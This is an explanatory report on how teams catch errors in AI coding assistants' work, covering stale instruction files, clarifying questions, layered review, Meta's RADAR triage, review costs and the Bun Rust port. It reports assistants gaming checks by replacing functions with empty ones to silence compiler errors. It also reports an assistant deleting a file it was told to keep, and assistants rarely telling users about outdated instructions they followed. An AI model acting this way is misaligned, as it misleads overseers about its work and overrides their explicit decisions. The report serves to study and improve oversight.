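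Outdated paths and commands seem to do less harm than outdated conventions, because the assistant usually discovers that they don't work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* reports 732 runs on 22 bug fixes, with one line of the instruction file left outdated, corrected or removed. The assistants fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. They followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but in 84 other runs they never followed an outdated pointer to code the task didn't require.

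Even then, the problem was easy to miss. With the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs, but the harness didn't report an error. Across the experiment, assistants followed an outdated line in 133 of the runs where it was still in the file. They told the user about it in 21 of these and never corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

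### When the assistant has the fact but gets it wrong

An assistant can also receive a correct fact and misunderstand it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website. Each assistant first questioned a simulated client. Then one copy of the assistant wrote the software while another, with the same conversation in its context, answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the assistants answered incorrectly for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

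When an assistant gave a wrong answer about any requirement, explained or not, its code for that requirement passed the tests 33.9% to 68.4% of the time, compared with 86.3% to 91.3% after a correct answer. A language model graded the answers, so some grades may be wrong. Still, a developer could use wrong answers as a warning by asking the assistant, before it edits anything, what should happen in a specific case, such as what a wholesale customer of the shop owes after paying five days late.

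Loss during a long session is harder to reproduce. Mohammadi and colleagues stated 16 rules once and then gave an assistant up to 96 unrelated tasks in a row. In seven trials, it followed every rule to the end, after about 140,000 tokens. But the rules stayed in the model's context throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a harness drops or summarises old text. In the real sessions Tang and colleagues studied, some assistants did lose earlier decisions. One went back to a style the developer had replaced, and another deleted a file the developer had asked it to keep.

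### Notes tied to the code

No single remedy works for all five failures in every situation.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notes tied to the code | Facts that the assistant didn't find, and notes that are out of date | Facts nobody recorded, and notes that the assistant misunderstands |
| Questions before acting | Facts that only a person knows, and misunderstandings if the assistant explains its reading | Gaps that the assistant doesn't notice |
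| Tests written by someone else | Any of the five failures, if the tester knows the right behaviour | Mistakes that the tester shares |
| Review against an outside source | Any of the five, if the source covers the point | Facts that the source leaves out |
| Gradual release with rollback | Any of the five, if the damage shows in something the team watches | Rare, delayed or irreversible effects |

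*Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) proposes attaching facts directly to important pieces of code. A developer gives a function a note that states which business rule the function carries out, what else it relates to and which tests support the note. When those tests pass, the system stores hashes of the function, the note, the function's stated conditions and the list of tests. If any of these later changes, it marks the note as stale until someone runs the tests again.

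Gao annotated 17 functions in three Python libraries and made 50 changes to the code, notes or test commands. The system flagged all 50 and raised no false alarms on 17 unrelated edits to the same files. The comparison with a plain text copy of the notes, which flagged none, is uninformative because a text file cannot detect changes.

A separate test showed that plain text can instruct an assistant just as well as the annotated notes. A model that received the facts as ordinary written rules named exactly the right tests for all 11 planned changes. With the annotated notes, it did so for nine, and for the other two it chose a broader set that included the right tests. The main benefit of Gao's system is therefore detecting outdated facts.

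Marking a note as stale shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to check whether the note is wrong. A note can also be false from the start if its tests don't cover its claim. Gao's system protects only annotated functions, whereas the script in *Codified Context* watches every file that has a specification. But that script compares whole files, so any edit can trigger a warning, even if it doesn't affect the specification.

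The stale mark wouldn't have helped in the shop's case, because the assistant edited the settings file and Gao's system links a change to a note only if the change touches the annotated lines. But the note itself could have prevented the mistake if a developer had listed `grace_days_wholesale` among the things the function relates to, because the assistant's search for that name would have found the note.

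### Questions before acting

An assistant can ask questions to learn facts that someone knows but hasn't written down. Li and colleagues tested two models without questions, with questions, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Tasks completed | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

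Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Of the nine models Li and colleagues compared, GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks with questions.

The assistants in that experiment had instructions to clarify the requirements before coding. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left assistants to judge when to ask. They removed three to five essential facts from each task and provided a tool for asking a simulated person. On programming tasks, four models succeeded 67.3% to 84.7% of the time when they had all the facts, but only 1.3% to 9.4% of the time when they had to ask for the missing ones. The models asked about 24% to 36% of the missing facts. These models are older than the ones Li and colleagues tested, so newer assistants may ask more readily.

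The timing of questions also matters. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many that arise only once it has begun work, so it also needs a way to pause and ask later.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a related problem by giving assistants repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. Nearly every run that needed help gathered enough evidence to show that it did, yet 34.0% continued until they had used up their budget. A tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%.

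None of this would have led the assistant to ask about the shop's setting, because its search seemed to give a clear answer. The shop could require the assistant to ask before certain actions, such as deleting a setting, however certain it seems. Because the developer also believed the search was enough, they would then have to pass the question to someone who knows how billing works.

### Checks from outside the assistant's context

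Tests, review and gradual release don't depend on the assistant noticing a problem. They can catch any of the five failures, but only if they use information that the assistant didn't supply.

Tests written by someone else can catch problems that the assistant's own tests might miss. In one of Xu and Wu's runs where Codex CLI rewrote working code, it replaced a type that the project's original tests still needed to import, so those tests failed. If the assistant had updated the tests along with the code, they would probably have passed.

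A separate tester may still depend on the assistant for facts. If the tester works from the assistant's description of the settings change, they will write tests that assume both settings are unused. A tester who works from the wholesale contract would probably include a case where a customer pays within the grace period. But if the tester has an outdated copy of the contract, correct code could fail the test.

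Reviewers have the same difficulty when they see only the diff. Jarmak writes that in a large codebase neither the assistant nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer lacks the necessary evidence unless the surrounding software records it. The shop's live program could log the name of each setting it reads, and CI could add the totals to any pull request that deletes a setting:

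```text
Settings deleted in this change    Reads in the last 90 days
logo_2019                                                  0
grace_days_wholesale                                      41
```

A reviewer who saw the second line would reject the deletion without needing to know how the function builds the name. The log is also incomplete, because it wouldn't show that the accountant reads a setting by hand, and it could show no reads for months of a setting that the program uses only at the end of the year.

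Gradual release is the last chance to catch a misreading before it affects everyone. The team gives the new version to a small share of customers, compares them with the rest, and rolls back if something looks wrong. This can work even if nobody knows the fact the assistant was missing, as long as the resulting error causes a visible change.

The deleted setting would be hard to notice this way. Suppose the shop has 200 wholesale customers, and one in ten pays a few days late each month. A release to 5% of them reaches ten customers, so the shop would expect one wrong fee in the first month. That fee would hardly stand out in the totals, and the team would probably continue the release unless the customer complained. Before the release, the shop could find the problem by recalculating last year's late fees with both versions of the settings and comparing the results.

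The shop must release its settings gradually, as well as its code. If every server reads the same settings file, the deletion affects all 200 customers at once. Rolling back restores the deleted line but doesn't refund the fees the shop has already charged.

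## How do the layers combine, and what do they cost?

The deletion of the billing setting passed every layer because all of them relied on the same mistaken assumption. Teams use several layers because many other faults that get past one are caught by the next. Extra layers help less if they often miss the same faults as the others.

### Why several layers catch less than expected

Suppose assistants write 100 faulty changes for the online shop. Automatic checks alone would catch 60 of them, plan validation alone 30, and human review alone 40. These numbers are invented.

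If the misses are independent, a fault that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Multiplying 100 faults by each layer's miss rate then gives 16.8 that get past all three, compared with 40 that get past automatic checks alone.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 faults rest on a shared misreading that no layer can detect. The layers still catch 60, 30 and 40 faults, but all of those catches must come from the other 80. Among those 80, the checks miss 20, plan validation misses 50 and review misses 40:

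```text
Independent misses:   100 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.60             = 16.8

20 undetectable:      80 × (20/80) × (50/80) × (40/80)     =  6.25
                      plus the 20 that no layer can detect = 26.25
```

Over 50% more faults get through, although each layer's catch rate is the same. A team that measured its layers one at a time couldn't tell the two cases apart. With these three rates, anywhere from 0 to 40 faults could get through, depending on how much the catches overlap.

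The second case also affects which layer to add next. A fourth layer that caught half of the detectable faults would stop about three more. A layer that caught half of the misreadings and nothing else would stop ten. A reviewer who only compared billing changes with the wholesale contract could therefore be more useful than another general check.

In practice, different layers miss some of the same errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 AI-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a comparison with the official fix. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the wrong patches at medium effort and 25 at high effort. If those misses had been independent, about 12 wrong patches would have passed both reviews. In fact 24 did, so requiring approval from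 both would have caught only one more wrong patch than the high-effort review alone.

Some of these misses may not be the reviewer's fault. In a separate analysis, Opus 5.5 classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as cases where the stronger test checks behaviour that the bug report doesn't require. A reviewer with only the report can't be expected to know about that behaviour, just as the shop's reviewers couldn't know the contract's terms from the diff.

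Layers can also depend on each other's results. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of respondents wanted CI or tests to pass before they reviewed an AI-written change. If CI skips the tests and reports success, those reviewers start out wrongly believing that the change passed. Jarmak likewise describes reliability as a chain, in which a weakness at one stage can invalidate conclusions drawn later.

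### Sorting changes by risk

Teams can save effort by using fewer layers for safer changes. To judge how safe a change is, they can ask whether they could undo it and everything it causes, how many people and systems it reaches, and whether the existing tests would fail if it were wrong.

For the shop, the answers might lead to these rules:

| What the change needs | Reversibility | Reach | Test coverage | Example |
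|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | Reverting the code restores everything | One page or internal tool | Tests cover the changed lines | Showing a longer date on the invoice page |
| Approval from a named owner | Reverting works, but someone may have to correct bills or emails | A group of customers | Tests cover some cases | Changing wholesale payment terms |
| An approved plan, then the owner's approval | The change deletes data or has effects that nobody can undo | All customers or several systems | Tests can't reproduce live conditions | Recalculating the stored due dates |

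The strictest requirement should apply. A well-tested script that overwrites live data still needs an approved plan, because good tests don't make overwritten data recoverable.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development around AI, makes a similar distinction. It recommends letting the assistant edit without asking for permission each time if the specification is precise, the change affects little of the system and tests already cover the code. Plans for riskier changes go to a technical lead or architect.

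GitLab's playbook also rates whole repositories on CI, documentation, testing and review practice. A repository must reach the second of three levels above "not ready" in all four areas before assistants do more than complete lines of code. For testing, that level requires integration tests and stored outputs to compare against.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example of sorting, a system called RADAR that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR first excludes some changes, such as human-written changes to code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then ranks each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. By default, a human-written change must rank among the safest 5% to qualify, while AI-written changes from approved task templates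 can qualify if they are among the safest 50%.

A template must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and it has a daily limit on merges. A language model then reviews each change. The change passes this step only if the model gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and places every edit in a category considered safe, such as formatting or added tests. Finally, RADAR runs deterministic checks.

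Meta reverted changes that went through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. These ratios are weak evidence of the quality of the automated review, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause problems. A fairer test would send some of the eligible changes to human reviewers at random and compare the results.

Reviewers' sense of risk differs from Meta's in one important case. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

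| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest gap is for reorganised code, which RADAR's language model classifies as safe if its behaviour stays the same. The risk is in that condition, because someone has to establish that the behaviour hasn't changed. The gap between authors may be exaggerated, because the question about AI came second and was worded slightly differently.

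A change can also end up in the wrong category if the assistant and the reviewing model misread it in the same way. RADAR's model classifies the removal of unused code as safe. The shop's assistant mistook the setting it was removing for an unused one, and a reviewing model with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. The shop would do better to sort changes by file path, so that any edit to the billing settings needs an owner's approval, however harmless it looks.

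Predicting how much review a pull request will need is harder than predicting whether it will be accepted. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tested models that used only information available when someone opens a pull request. The models predicted acceptance well but explained little of the variation in the number of comments or the time to merge. The researchers recommend using such models only as advice. Acceptance is also a poor measure of safety, because many pull requests merge without any visible review.

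### What each layer costs

People's time is probably the largest cost, although the best figures come from before most code was AI-written. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of other research, cites a Google figure that developers actively spend about 60 minutes on a change they wrote between sending it for review and submitting it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code.

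The amount of code to review is rising quickly. At Meta, lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, so the amount of code per developer about tripled. If a developer who spent 10% to 15% of the week on review had to read three times as much at the same speed, review would take 30% to 45% of the week. The share of Meta's changes that get a review within 24 hours is already falling.

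Coding assistants can also increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous assistants raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference to later stages such as review and testing, though the figures alone don't show which stage caused it.

AI-written code takes slightly more discussion to review than human-written code. Reviews of human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), so the 11.8% increase mentioned earlier, which comes from the same paper, is about one extra round in every five reviews.

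Delays vary much more. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), assistants' pull requests took 3.8 times as long to merge if they changed CI configuration. The extra time may be worthwhile, since those files control the other checks. In a second dataset, half of the pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure merged within 31 minutes, which the paper attributes to merges without human review.

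Pull requests that include tests also tend to take longer to close, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026). The median time was 4.2 hours with tests and 1.0 without for Claude, and 24.1 hours with tests and 5.5 without for Copilot, while Codex's pull requests closed within two minutes with or without them. The tests may not be the cause, since Claude's pull requests with tests were also larger, changing a median of 1,736 lines compared with 183 for those without.

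Data on the cost of running CI is much scarcer. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) lists wasted CI runs, extra token use and tired maintainers as likely effects of conflicting pull requests but measures none of them. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), an account of a system that runs assistants continuously, reports that the system costs $305 to $405 a month, including $50 to $100 for CI. The system had merged more than 1,094 pull requests. The monthly figure is based on flat-rate subscriptions and excludes the time of the people who run the system.

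AI review is cheap by comparison. Shen and colleagues recorded these results for each review of a Django patch:

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 | 22 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 | 39 seconds |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 | 49 seconds |
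| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 | 30 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 | 59 seconds |

Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost about 41 cents for each additional wrong patch it caught. Raising it from medium to high effort cost $2.30 per additional catch.

The developer time spent on false alarms can cost more than the reviews themselves. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at medium effort would catch about 88 of the 167 wrong ones and reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones, for $95 in model fees. If a developer needed 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm (an assumed figure), the 48 would take 12 hours. The reviews would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to about 9%.

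### The Bun port

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, merged a change far too large for anyone to review line by line. It moved Bun, a widely used tool he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

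The final diff added 1,009,272 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, which is more than a year of full-time work. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand.

Sumner began by writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and he tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Three kinds of check then did most of the work:

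- The compiler reported about 16,000 errors once the code was in place, and the assistants worked through them. At first, some assistants silenced errors by replacing functions with empty ones. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped.
- Bun's test suite has about 60,000 tests. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of Bun. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and he confirmed that they were really running.
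- Two AI reviewers examined each change with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong. In one case, they found code that would have freed the same piece of memory twice, although it had compiled.

Sumner also read the guide and much of the code, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When something went wrong, he usually changed the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

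By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside one kind of assertion, but the Rust version removes that code from the released program. One such assertion also updated a list of files, so the released program no longer updated the list, while the developers' test builds still did. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen nearly identical lines.

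In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects that Bun's tests had missed plenty of bugs in the old code, so they are a weak reason to trust a million new lines that no person has reviewed. Kelley is openly hostile to Sumner, but the objection is serious. The tests can show only that the behaviour they cover survived the port, and the 19 regressions show that some behaviour didn't. However, the port also relies on Rust's compiler to catch many memory errors. About 4% of the new code is in sections where the compiler can't give its full guarantees.

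The port has worked in practice so far. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy on his computer. Bun has since released the port in version 1.4.

Few projects could copy this approach safely, because it relied on an old program that defined exactly what the new one should do and on thousands of existing tests that could compare the two. The shop had neither when it changed its payment terms, since the old code was wrong.

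### Whether a person must understand the code

The Bun port is an extreme case of a choice that many teams now face. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that assistants write too much code for people to read, so quality has to come from constraints such as tests, security scans and architecture rules. People should step in when those constraints fail or a decision needs judgement. Anthropic's playbook also says that line-by-line review can't keep up, and it reserves human review for regulated and critical code.

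Both keep some human review. Osmani still reads some code and warns that assistants can fail when information is missing or a task is ambiguous. Under Anthropic's playbook, a code owner must approve each pull request, but should concentrate on whether the change meets its purpose and whether the risk is acceptable.

*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that human review is no longer worth its cost, because AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer faults for people to find while human review costs as much as ever. Shen and colleagues' results don't support this yet, because every setting they tested accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The results also don't show that people would have done better, since no study has established how often people generally catch faults in assistants' pull requests.

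Other developers believe that somebody must understand a change before it merges, however many checks it passes. Before reviewing AI-written code, 41.8% of respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. One respondent wouldn't treat a change as ready if "no human can explain or maintain it".

Catching faults is only one reason for this view. A team that doesn't understand its code will find it harder to repair the program in an emergency or to notice when the next plan is wrong. Review also teaches newcomers how a project works, but some respondents said they no longer write educational comments on what looks like unedited AI output.

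A team can sometimes understand a program without reading every line. Sumner says his team can maintain the Rust version because it closely follows the Zig code they already knew. That argument wouldn't apply to a team whose assistant had designed the program from scratch.

In practice, the two sides agree about many changes. Most survey respondents would accept simple AI-written cleanup that had passed CI, and Anthropic's playbook keeps human review for critical code. They differ most over changes in between, such as large reorganisations of code meant to preserve behaviour.

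A team can test its choice by having people closely read a random sample of the changes that merged on checks alone. If they read 50 and find no faults, the share of faulty changes could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 changes with no faults found. The readers should also have the contracts and other outside sources, or they could miss the same faults as the checks.
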